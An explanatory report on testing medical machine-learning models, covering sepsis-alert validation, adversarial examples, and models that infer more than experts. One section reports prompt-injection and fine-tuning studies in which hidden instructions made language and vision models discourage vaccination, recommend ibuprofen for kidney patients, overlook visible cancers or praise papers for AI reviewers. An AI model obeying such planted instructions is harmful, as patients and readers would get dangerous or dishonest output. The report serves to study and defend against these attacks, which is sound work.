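Version 2 outperformed version 1 at every site. On the same patients, version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But most of version 2's alerts were still false, with four to eight patients flagged for each one who had sepsis. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but not the most accurate alerts, because sepsis was rarest there. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could have received far too many or far too few alerts.

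The 60% figure also leaves some patients out. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there.

Performativity might have inflated the results. Doctors saw version 2's alerts during the study, and an alert could prompt them to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the study's definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues point out that sepsis rates did not change significantly after the switch to version 2, but version 1's alerts might have raised the earlier rates in the same way. Two studies avoided this problem because doctors did not see version 2's scores. Dutta and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.89 under the same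 general definition of sepsis, and a study at Tufts Medicine in Boston measured 0.86. Both are within the range from the four live sites, so any inflation of the AUROC there was probably modest.

### How the question changes the score

The Tufts study, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), mainly examined the choice between evaluating a model by patient and by prediction, which readers of a published AUROC may never notice. A model that produces a score every 15 minutes can produce hundreds for one patient. Researchers usually reduce these to one number per patient, such as the highest score before sepsis began, and check whether the model ever flagged the right people. They can instead treat each score as a separate prediction and check whether sepsis followed within the next few hours.

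On the same 31,951 hospitalisations, the first method gave an AUROC of 0.86 and the second gave 0.62. By the first method, there were about six false alerts for each true one, and by the second there were 24. One reason for the difference is that the first method ignores false alerts that come long before a patient develops sepsis. Another is that patients without sepsis had a median stay of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with it, so they had much less time to set off an alert. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do, an early false alert could silence a later true one, and the AUROC fell to 0.53.

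Other studies found a smaller drop. At the four health systems, the AUROC for individual predictions of sepsis within four hours was between 0.75 and 0.86. The Tufts figure may be lower partly because Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for each hour after admission and then averaged the results. Under that method, a model's score doesn't improve if it predicts higher risk soon after arrival, when sepsis is more likely. Tuttle and colleagues also tested the version that Epic ships, without local tuning.

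The better way to count depends on how a hospital uses the model. If the hospital uses it to put patients on a watch list, it needs to know whether the model picks the right patients. If each alert interrupts a nurse, the hospital needs to know how often an alert is right, and only the count of individual predictions gives an idea of that.

A model's measured performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues tested one model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the Boston area, using three standard definitions. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition that the US government uses for hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under Sepsis-3, which is common in research, and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance. Yet a smaller share of alerts was correct under the quality-reporting definition than under Sepsis-3 (about 7% against 11%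 at a balanced threshold), because it counts fewer than half as many patients as having sepsis.

The definition alone accounts for the gap between 0.94 and 0.85, which is almost as large as the gap between the best and worst of the four health systems. A hospital whose model scores lower than advertised should therefore check that it is measuring the same thing before concluding that its patients are different.

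### Why some models travel

The sepsis model Sepsis Watch kept its performance in a new place without retraining. Duke University in North Carolina built it from records dated October 2014 to December 2015. Valan, Prakash and colleagues tested it on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at four emergency departments in Ohio, in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (2025). The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960, despite the move to another state, a gap of about five years and a pandemic. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review of sepsis treatment, describes such results as uncommon.

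One possible explanation is that Sepsis Watch had an easier task. The Ohio test covered only patients who came through emergency departments, and only their first 36 hours. Many people in an emergency department are not very ill, which makes the sickest easier to pick out. At Mass General Brigham, version 2 of Epic's model also did best in the emergency department, where its AUROC for individual predictions was 0.90, compared with 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The two health systems where it scored above 0.85 were also those where most sepsis began in the emergency department. Sepsis Watch might therefore do much worse on a cancer ward.

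The Ohio test also used the definition of sepsis that Duke had developed for the model, but the Michigan researchers tested Epic's first model against a definition it had not been built to predict. Version 2 did much better in tests that used Sepsis-3, the definition Epic had trained it on. A model seems more likely to work in a new place if what it predicts means the same thing there. Clinical measurements are probably safer to predict than billing codes, because hospitals use the codes differently.

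Local tuning may help, but it can't be essential. Sepsis Watch had none in Ohio, and version 2 of the Epic model still reached 0.86 per patient at Tufts without it. The first Epic model's use of antibiotic orders probably doesn't explain all of its troubles either, because Sepsis Watch also uses medication data.

The evidence for Sepsis Watch is also limited, because the researchers tested it on old records rather than in live use, and several of them worked at the Duke institute that developed it. A preprint of the study, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, reports that at the threshold that caught 60% of cases, between 16% and 24% of alerts were correct. A model can therefore perform well at new sites and still send mostly false alarms. The share of correct alerts was about the same for Epic's version 2, though the two studies counted alerts differently.

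### Testing before use and monitoring afterwards

No list of features can guarantee that a model will work in a new hospital, so Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run it silently on their own patients before anyone acts on its scores. A trial with 100 sepsis cases is enough to estimate a sensitivity near 60% to within about ten percentage points, at 95% confidence. If 3% of patients develop sepsis, that takes about 3,300 encounters. The hospital should use the definition of sepsis it wants to act on and count alerts the way its staff will receive them. It should also check how well the model performs before doctors start treatment, since an alert about a patient already on antibiotics adds little.

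A good trial result shows how a model performed in the hospital as it was during the trial. How quickly performance decays after that varies a lot. Google Flu Trends went wrong within a year of its launch, but Sepsis Watch still worked about five years after its training data ended. Dutta and colleagues detected no decline in version 2's weekly AUROC, but their study lasted just under six months, which is too short to show how the model will perform after several years.

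Monitoring can catch some kinds of change much sooner than others. From the first day, a hospital can track a model's inputs, such as patients' ages or the share of missing blood tests. This would reveal a new mix of patients, but not a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome. Google needed the CDC's figures to find the error in its flu estimates, because a surge of searches by worried healthy people looks much like a surge by sick ones.

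Outcomes take longer to collect, especially in a small hospital. Suppose a hospital has five sepsis cases a week and its model's sensitivity falls from 60% to 40%. The model then catches about two cases a week instead of three, which is easy to mistake for random variation. With a conventional statistical test, the hospital would need about 47 cases, or more than nine weeks, to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. Mass General Brigham, with around 240 cases a week by the Sepsis-3 definition, could detect it almost at once.

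When doctors act on a model's alerts, they change the outcomes used to judge it, an effect called performativity. Suppose a model flags 200 patients, 50 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. If doctors prevent 20 of those cases, only 30 alerts will look correct, and the measured success rate will fall from 25% to 15% because the alerts worked. Retraining on these records could teach the model that those 20 patients had been at low risk. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, which describes how Duke introduced Sepsis Watch, warns that any retraining will have to account for such feedback loops.

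Wong and colleagues say there is no standard solution. A hospital could hide the alerts for a random group of patients and track their outcomes, but it would have to justify withholding warnings that might help. The four health systems could not even run both Epic versions silently for a while, because they already depended on the alerts for patient care.

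## How small, deliberate changes to an input can fool a model

Leakage, shortcuts and changing conditions cause unintended failures, but people can also make a model fail on purpose. Manipulability is how easily someone can steer a model to a wrong output by altering its input or training data.

An error caused by a deliberate change to an input differs from an ordinary error because an attacker searches for it. Suppose a model misclassifies one photograph in 1,000. Someone who gives it ordinary photographs will seldom see a mistake, but an attacker who can try thousands of small changes to one photograph needs only one that works. The low error rate gives no protection because it applies to photographs drawn at random, not to those an attacker has chosen. The danger depends on what attackers can change, how much they know about the model and how many attempts they get.

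### The discovery of adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model err. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) dates the first formal description of such inputs to 2004, when researchers studied how spammers got past email filters. Spammers changed words that anyone could read, but researchers were later surprised to find that changes too small to see could fool the best image classifiers.

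In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a wrong answer. They found one for every image they tried. In one demonstration, changes that people could hardly notice made a network label a row of different photographs "ostrich".

Random changes fool a model far less than deliberate ones. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still labeled about half correctly. When they made deliberate changes about a sixteenth as large, it labeled none correctly. One of their networks misread only 1.6% of ordinary test digits, but they could make it misread every image in its training set.

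A small change designed to fool a model is very unlikely to occur by chance. Finlayson and colleagues therefore argue that adversarial examples don't show a model to be inaccurate or unreliable in itself. A model that is easily fooled by them can still be reliable where nobody uses them.

### The gradient-sign method

The search that Szegedy and colleagues used was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a much faster method, which calculates the altered input x′ in one step:

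x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

- **x** is the original input, which for an image is a list of pixel brightnesses.
- **y** is the correct label.
- **θ** (theta) stands for the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. The attack leaves them alone.
- **J** is the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the model's output is.
- **∇ₓ J** is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. It gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter.
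- **sign** keeps only the direction of each of these numbers, replacing positive ones with +1 and negative ones with −1.
- **ε** (epsilon) is the amount by which each pixel changes.

If the gradients for three pixels are 0.8, −0.1 and 0.3, and ε is 0.007, the method brightens the first and third pixels by 0.007 and darkens the second by the same amount. Training a network uses almost the same calculation, but it adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, while the attack adjusts the input to raise it.

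In the best-known example, an ε of 0.007 made a network classify a photograph of a panda as a gibbon. That is about the smallest step in brightness that an ordinary image file can store. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used a much larger ε of 0.25, which people can see but which still leaves the digits easy to read. One type of network, which misread about 1% of ordinary digits, got 89.4% of the altered ones wrong with an average confidence of 97.6%. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that a larger ε fools a model more often but is easier for people to notice.

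### Why an example made for one model can fool another

The formula requires the model's parameters, which a company can keep secret. An attacker without them can still make examples on a different model and hope that they also fool the target. Szegedy and colleagues tested this with two small networks that both classified all their training images correctly. Images altered to fool the larger network also fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time, while random noise about one and a half times as large never did. Across all the pairs of models they reported, the rate ranged from 2% to 87%.

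Goodfellow and colleagues attribute transfer to similarities between models trained for the same task. If two models have learned similar rules, a change that raises the loss of one will tend to raise the loss of the other. As evidence, they found that when a deep network and a much simpler model both misread an altered digit, the two models gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. With nine wrong answers available, chance agreement would be far lower.

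They also proposed that networks are easy to fool because they respond almost linearly to changes in the input, so that many tiny changes add up. This part of the explanation is weaker, because *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks responded less linearly along the direction of the attack than in random directions. The attack works whether or not the explanation is right.

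Medicine may be especially vulnerable to attacks that transfer between models. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) note in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* that most successful medical image models start from one of a few publicly available networks. They attacked three such models, for diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs and melanoma, and succeeded both with and without access to the model's parameters.

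### Glasses that fool face recognition

An attacker who can't edit an image file may still be able to change what the camera records. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues tested this in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016). They trained two face-recognition networks, one on 10 people and the other on 143, with three of the researchers in both groups. The networks recognised all three correctly in every ordinary photograph. The researchers then calculated coloured patterns for spectacle frames, printed them for about $0.22 a pair and wore them.

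Frames designed to prevent recognition worked in 80% to 100% of photographs. Each researcher also tried to pass as a randomly chosen person, once against each network. Four of these six attempts succeeded in more than 87% of photographs, including one in which a man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich. The other two succeeded in about 16% of photographs, and in none when the researchers required a minimum confidence for a match.

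The conditions favoured the attackers, who knew the networks' parameters and took the photographs indoors, at a fixed distance and in steady light. The experiment shows that an attack can still work after being printed and photographed, but not that the same glasses would work against a street camera.

### Poisoned data and hidden instructions

Altering an input affects one output at a time. Data poisoning corrupts the data that developers use to train a model, so it can affect everyone who later uses the model, even if their own inputs are genuine. For example, someone might add wrongly labelled scans to a public collection. If the errors occur only with certain inputs, such as those involving a particular drug, an ordinary test may miss them.

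Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in material the model reads. The model receives this material together with the user's request, so it may follow the hidden instruction as if the user had written it. The attacker needs no access to the model's parameters.

*Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* describes experiments with 1,200 patient notes in which researchers tried to make GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 discourage COVID-19 vaccination, prescribe ibuprofen more often and order unnecessary tests. They changed either the background instructions that an app adds to a user's question or the data used to refine the model. The related paper *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that both methods can change a model's advice substantially. Some manipulated outputs recommended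 ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease. The models could also give plausible reasons for bad advice, which makes the advice harder for a non-specialist to recognize as bad.

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (2025), Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues tested whether hidden instructions could make models overlook cancer. They used images, including scans, skin photographs and tissue slides, from 18 patients with clearly visible, confirmed cancers. They asked four models to describe each image, with and without an added instruction to say that the organ looked healthy. They put the instruction in the text of the request, in the image itself or in the image before it.

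| Model | Cancers missed without the instruction | Cancers missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Faint lettering worked about as well as conspicuous lettering on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but less well on the two Claude models. The models also missed many cancers without any attack, so none was fit to read these images alone. Because every image showed cancer, the study could not test whether an instruction can make a model report a cancer that isn't there.

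### Defences and how attackers broke them

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the most direct defence, adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model to label them correctly. The error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but when the model was wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4%. Other simple defences barely helped. The error rate was 91.1% when they combined twelve networks and 86% to 90% when they trained on random noise.

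These tests used only the one-step attack. Researchers soon developed stronger attacks that repeat the step many times, and many later defences failed against attacks designed for them. Papernot and colleagues published a defence called defensive distillation in 2016, and Carlini and Wagner broke it the next year. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had just accepted, and broke six completely and one partly. Those seven defences made the gradient hard for an attacker to use but didn't remove the errors, which an attacker could still find in other ways.

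The same thing has happened with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safety rules. Their attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the developers had reported that attackers' success rates were near zero.

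Finlayson and colleagues explain that defence is harder than attack because a defender has to stop every possible attack, while an attacker has to find only one that works. They add that general-purpose defences at the time made models noticeably less accurate. Some defences come with a mathematical proof that no change below a stated size can alter the output. But such a proof covers only the type of change it specifies, and rotating an image to a chosen angle can fool some models.

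Newer models may resist prompt injection better. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on questions about 100 clips of surgical video. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 74% to 22% when misleading text appeared on screen throughout, while the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 80% to 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's output sometimes included a warning that the text didn't match the video. Accuracy fell to 24% for o4-mini-high and 16% for Qwen 2.5-VL.

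Asking a model to reason step by step did not reliably protect it from false text. On ten clips that showed bleeding but came with text saying there was none, step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen's accuracy from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%. False text could also make models report bleeding when there was none.

Developers had released newer models by the time the study appeared in July 2026, so its figures don't apply directly to the models in use at the end of that year. The improvement between the two Gemini models is encouraging, but a loss of 30 percentage points is far too large for an operating theatre. A hospital would need to test the exact model it plans to use, with attacks designed for that model and its defences.

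### Who could alter the input, and who would gain

The risk to an expert depends on whether someone has both the opportunity and a reason to alter the input. A radiologist whose model receives images directly from the hospital's own scanner is fairly safe. The risk is higher if the images come from outside on a disc, as Clusmann and colleagues point out they often do. A lawyer who uses a language model to summarise the opposing side's documents is more exposed still, because the opponent writes the documents and would benefit from a misleading summary. In July 2025, the news outlet Nikkei Asia reported a similar tactic in science, where 17 research papers posted online contained hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to praise them.

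Medical billing in the United States gives doctors and hospitals both the opportunity and a motive to fool a model. They prepare the claims that insurers pay, and insurers use machine learning to screen those claims. Finlayson and colleagues imagine an insurer that pays for mole removal only if a model classifies a photograph of the mole as melanoma. The dermatologist takes the photograph and receives the fee. A dishonest dermatologist could send a picture of another patient's mole, but the insurer might detect this, because skin photographs can be nearly as distinctive as fingerprints. An invisible change to the right patient's photograph would pass that check. In a demonstration, such a change took a model from more than 99% confidence that a mole was benign to 100% confidence that it was malignant.

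As of 2019, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no such attack in real healthcare, but cruder manipulation of insurance claims was common. In "upcoding", a provider bills for a more expensive service than the one performed. Other practices are harder to judge. The Endocrine Society, a medical association, advised doctors treating patients with obesity to list the conditions that make up metabolic syndrome, such as high blood pressure, instead of billing for the syndrome itself, because insurers were likely to refuse that claim. The codes on such a claim are all accurate, but the doctor has chosen them to get the claim approved.

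A doctor might also manipulate a model to correct its mistake. In an example from Finlayson and colleagues, a doctor is certain that a patient needs an opioid but expects an insurer's model to refuse it, so the doctor words the record to get approval. *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning* (Slee, 2019) argues that adversarial examples closely resemble workarounds of this kind, and that the remedies Finlayson and colleagues propose may do more harm than good. Allowing such changes would leave the insurer open to fraud, but patients would be stuck with the model's errors if every change were blocked.

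Blue Cross says that AI-assisted coding by hospitals added $942 million to costs in two years without any matching increase in treatment, but hospitals dispute this, according to KLIF's *Blue Cross Says AI-Enabled Hospital Coding Added $942 Million In Costs* (2026). LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* that companies that make the billing tools blame the billing system instead. Even if Blue Cross is right, this is evidence of a motive to shape claims, not of an attack on an insurer's model.

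Where tampering is possible, Finlayson and colleagues suggest recording a digital fingerprint of each image when it is taken, so that an insurer can later check whether anyone has changed the file. This would expose an edited photograph, but not one taken from a carefully chosen angle, nor a selective list of true billing codes.

### Whether people can be fooled too

Adversarial examples can also fool people who see them only briefly. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this on 38 people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They altered photographs to fool ten networks at once, each with an added layer that imitated the blurring of the human eye. Participants saw each picture for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

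The participants made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals. This might have been only because the changes made the pictures less clear, so Elsayed and colleagues also tested pictures with the same pattern of changes added upside down. People made fewer mistakes on those than when the pattern was upright. In another test, neither label they could choose was correct, and people chose the one the alteration favoured more often than chance would predict.

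However, the changes were large enough to see, and they generally didn't fool people who could look for as long as they liked. The study shows that people can be fooled too, but misleading a person who gets only a glimpse of a visible change is very different from fooling a network with an invisible one.

Networks confidently label some images that look meaningless to people. Zhou and Firestone reported in 2019 that around 90% of participants matched such images to the networks' labels more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reanalysed the data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) and found that this figure was misleading. With 48 labels to choose from, participants agreed with the network on only about 10% of images, compared with 2% by chance. None of the 335 participants agreed with it on more than half of the images.

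Some of the remaining agreement came from images that did look like the object, such as a chain-link fence. Dujmović and colleagues also ran a new experiment in which people chose from four labels for each image. When the wrong labels were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the wrong labels also suited the image's obvious colours and shapes, they chose it 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

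The type of test can also make people seem less capable than they are. *Can You Hear Me Now?* (Lepori and Firestone, 2022) used distorted recordings that a speech-recognition system understood but people reportedly heard as noise. Listeners struggled to transcribe the words, but they could sometimes complete a familiar phrase or solve a simple sum spoken in the recording. People may therefore process speech more like machines do than the transcription test suggested.

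Attackers can calculate a network's gradient exactly but not a brain's, so none of these experiments shows how easily people could be fooled if attackers had equal access to both. Elsayed and colleagues accept that people with unlimited time may have weaknesses that images designed for networks don't reveal. For now, a doctor who looks carefully at a plainly benign mole can catch the mistake when an invisible change has fooled a model. That check is much weaker for borderline moles, on which specialists disagree even when nobody has altered the image.

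## What it means for a model to infer more from data than experts can

Models that can be fooled by invisible changes to their input can also draw some conclusions from data that no expert can. Superhuman inference means drawing more accurate conclusions from data than the best human experts draw from the same data. The term applies to one task and one kind of data, so a model may infer more from a heart tracing than any cardiologist and still be useless for everything else a cardiologist does.

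### What makes a comparison fair

In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), the psychologists Dawes, Faust and Meehl set two conditions for a fair comparison between an expert and a formula. Both must use the same data, and the formula must be tested on cases that were not used to build it.

A claim that a model beats the best experts must meet two more conditions. First, the correct answers must come from a source independent of the experts' judgement. If a panel of radiologists decides the right answer for each scan, a model that finds a tumour they all missed will be marked wrong. Second, the experts must be strong and work in reasonable conditions. In 2025, Nori and colleagues at Microsoft reported that their diagnostic system solved up to 85.5% of a set of very hard published cases, while 21 practising doctors averaged 20%. But the doctors were generalists facing cases that would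 normally go to specialists, and they could not consult search engines, books or colleagues. The result is therefore informative about the system's ability, but it gives little evidence of how the system compares with a good specialist working in normal conditions.

### Weighing familiar cues

The oldest evidence concerns simple formulas applied to cues that experts already use. In 1954, Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies of predictions such as whether a patient would recover. The studies compared clinical prediction, in which an expert combines the facts mentally, with statistical prediction, in which a fixed rule combines them. The rule did at least as well as the experts in every study. By 1989, Dawes, Faust and Meehl cited nearly 100 studies with much the same result.

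*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found less one-sided results. Fixed rules were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Rules clearly outperformed experts in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts clearly outperformed rules in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equal. The experts' experience made little difference. These results suggest that a rule usually matches experts and often beats them, which is notable given how little a rule costs to run.

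In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes explains the pattern by arguing that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They recorded specific features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had almost no relationship to how long patients survived, but a formula that combined the features they had recorded did predict survival.

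### How a formula can beat the expert it copies

A formula can beat an expert even if it was fitted without any correct answers. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists on 861 psychiatric patients. Each psychologist saw a patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg then built a formula to imitate each psychologist by fitting a weighted sum of the 11 scores to that psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses.

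Goldberg measured accuracy as the correlation with the actual diagnosis, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The typical psychologist scored 0.28 and the typical imitation scored 0.31. By Dawes's count, 26 of the 29 formulas beat the psychologist they came from. An equation shows how this can happen:

psychologist's accuracy = G · Rₑ · Rₛ + C · √(1 − Rₑ²) · √(1 − Rₛ²)

- **Rₑ** is how well the best possible weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnosis.
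- **Rₛ** is how well a weighted sum predicts the psychologist's own ratings.
- **G** is how closely those two weighted sums agree.
- **C** measures whatever valid insight the psychologist has that a weighted sum can't capture, such as knowing that two scores matter only in combination.

The imitation always follows its own weights, so its Rₛ is 1, the second term is zero, and its accuracy is G · Rₑ. For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The imitation therefore scores 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The psychologist's first term is only 0.24, because it is also multiplied by the Rₛ of 0.77, and the second term, which reflects the psychologist's extra insight, adds less than 0.05.

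Much of the shortfall in Rₛ comes from inconsistency. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same set of scores differently on different days, which can only reduce accuracy. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists cancels out many of these variations. The average scored 0.35. A formula imitating the average scored slightly lower, at 0.33, because averaging had left little inconsistency for the formula to remove, and the formula still lost the psychologists' insight.

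Inconsistency is not the experts' only problem. Dawes and Corrigan tested formulas with randomly drawn weights, fixing only whether each cue counted for or against the prediction. The table gives average correlations with the actual outcome in four sets of judgements that Dawes reports.

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Formula imitating a judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
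| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades (judges from Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades (judges from Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights or better, and equal weights did better still. The judges' useful contribution was mainly their knowledge of which cues matter and in which direction. Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, found the same in hiring, where consistently applied random weights beat expert judgement in three datasets covering 847 people.

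Weights fitted to real outcomes can do better than equal weights, but only with enough data. Dawes suggests at least 15 to 20 cases for each cue. In the two student-grade comparisons, with 90 students and 10 cues, fitted weights scored 0.57 on new cases, worse than equal weights. With 861 psychiatric patients, they scored 0.46, well above both equal weights and the best of the 29 psychologists, who reached 0.39. A formula simple enough to work out by hand therefore inferred more from the questionnaire than any of the psychologists did. The correct answers were themselves clinical diagnoses, though they were based on more information than the questionnaire.

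Goldberg's result has had at least one apparent exception. Libby asked 43 loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and they were right about 74% of the time, compared with 72% for formulas imitating them. Goldberg reanalysed the data after rescaling some very lopsided financial ratios, and 72% of the formulas then beat the loan officers they imitated. A formula's advantage can thus depend on how its inputs are prepared.

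### Finding cues that experts cannot see

Neural networks can work directly from images or electrical signals, so they don't depend on an expert to specify which features to look for. Some have found information in such data that specialists did not know it contained.

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017; journal version 2018), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. The networks distinguished men from women with an AUROC of 0.97 on two separate groups of new patients. In the larger group, they estimated age to within 3.3 years on average, compared with 7.1 years for guessing the average age. Eye doctors had not thought that a photograph of the retina revealed a patient's sex. The claim that the networks are superhuman rests on this general belief, because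 the study did not test eye doctors on the task. Recorded sex is a strong standard for checking the networks' answers because it does not depend on anyone's reading of the photograph.

The network was less successful at predicting future heart attacks and strokes from the same photographs. Its AUROC was 0.70, compared with 0.66 for the patient's age alone. Only 150 patients in the test group had such an event, so the difference could be due to chance. A network that can infer age from a photograph of the eye will predict heart disease to some extent from age alone, which a doctor already knows.

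A more useful case is the electrocardiogram, a cheap and routine recording of the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Doctors normally need an ultrasound scan to see how strongly the heart pumps. In 2019, a team led by Zachi Attia at the Mayo Clinic trained a network on electrocardiograms from 44,959 patients who had also had the scan, then tested it on 52,870 others. According to the review *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, the network detected severely weakened pumping with an AUROC of 0.93, a sensitivity of 86.3% and a specificity of 85.7%, and a human reader can't extract this information from the same tracing.

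Some of the network's apparent mistakes may have been early warnings. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Role in Diagnosing Heart Failure*, another review, reports that patients whom the network flagged despite a normal scan were four times as likely to develop a weak heart later. Because the test judged the network against the scan, it may have understated what the network could detect.

The network's performance elsewhere has varied. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* (Bollmann, Pradler and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version cleared by the US regulator was also highly accurate across four American health systems. But *External validation of a deep learning electrocardiogram algorithm to detect ventricular dysfunction* (Attia, Tseng and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUROC of only 0.82 in a general population sample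 from two Russian cities.

As with the sepsis alerts, most of the network's alarms would be false in ordinary screening, because the condition is rare. If 1% of the people screened had it, only about 6% of those flagged would have it, even at the network's original accuracy. That may be good enough for choosing whom to scan. In a randomised trial of 22,641 patients (Yao et al., 2021), doctors who received the network's results diagnosed the condition in 2.1% of patients, compared with 1.6% for doctors who did not.

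### Why reading race from X-rays is also a warning

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On X-rays, the networks achieved an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.99, including on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data. Radiologists widely believe this task is almost impossible for people.

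The researchers largely failed to find out what the networks were using. A model given patients' age, sex, diseases and body size, but no image, reached only 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of the image, such as bone, made almost no difference, and neither did blanking out any one of nine squares. The networks still did well on images so heavily filtered that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

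A doctor has no use for a prediction of race, which the patient can simply state. The researchers worried that a network might pick up race while learning to do something else. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, tested this with a network trained only to detect disease. They froze every layer except the last, which they retrained to predict race. The network then identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.86, so the frozen layers already contained information about race.

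Being able to recover race from a network does not prove that the network uses race to make diagnoses. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* tests for this by training many versions of a network that detects enlarged hearts, varying how strongly each one encodes race. The more strongly a version encoded race, the more its error rates differed between Black and White patients, which suggests that race was acting as a shortcut. Some of the fairer versions were just as accurate, so removing the shortcut need not reduce accuracy.

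A radiologist who reviews the network's diagnoses can't easily catch such a shortcut, because the cue is invisible in the image. In earlier chest X-ray studies, the misleading cues were hospital markers that a careful person could see. To detect an invisible shortcut, a hospital has to compare error rates between groups of patients.

The result may not hold for every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound videos at more than one hospital, but their predictions of race were less accurate, carried over poorly and seemed to rely on other characteristics that differ between groups. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* reports that networks given heart MRI scans relied mainly on areas outside the heart. Accuracy fell almost to chance when the researchers cropped the images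 tightly around the heart, so an inference that seems to come from an organ may come from its surroundings.

### Predicting systems too complex for intuition

For some problems, experts know the relevant science but can't work out the consequences without a computer. For example, a protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into one particular shape out of an astronomical number of conceivable ones. On such problems, a fair test compares a machine learning model with a team of specialists using the best other software.

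Structural biologists hold such a contest, called CASP, every two years. Organisers give the teams the amino acid sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, so the teams cannot have seen the answers. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 placed the atoms of the protein backbone with a median error of 0.96 ångströms, which is less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best team's median error was 2.8 ångströms. AlphaFold also estimates the accuracy of each part of a structure it predicts.

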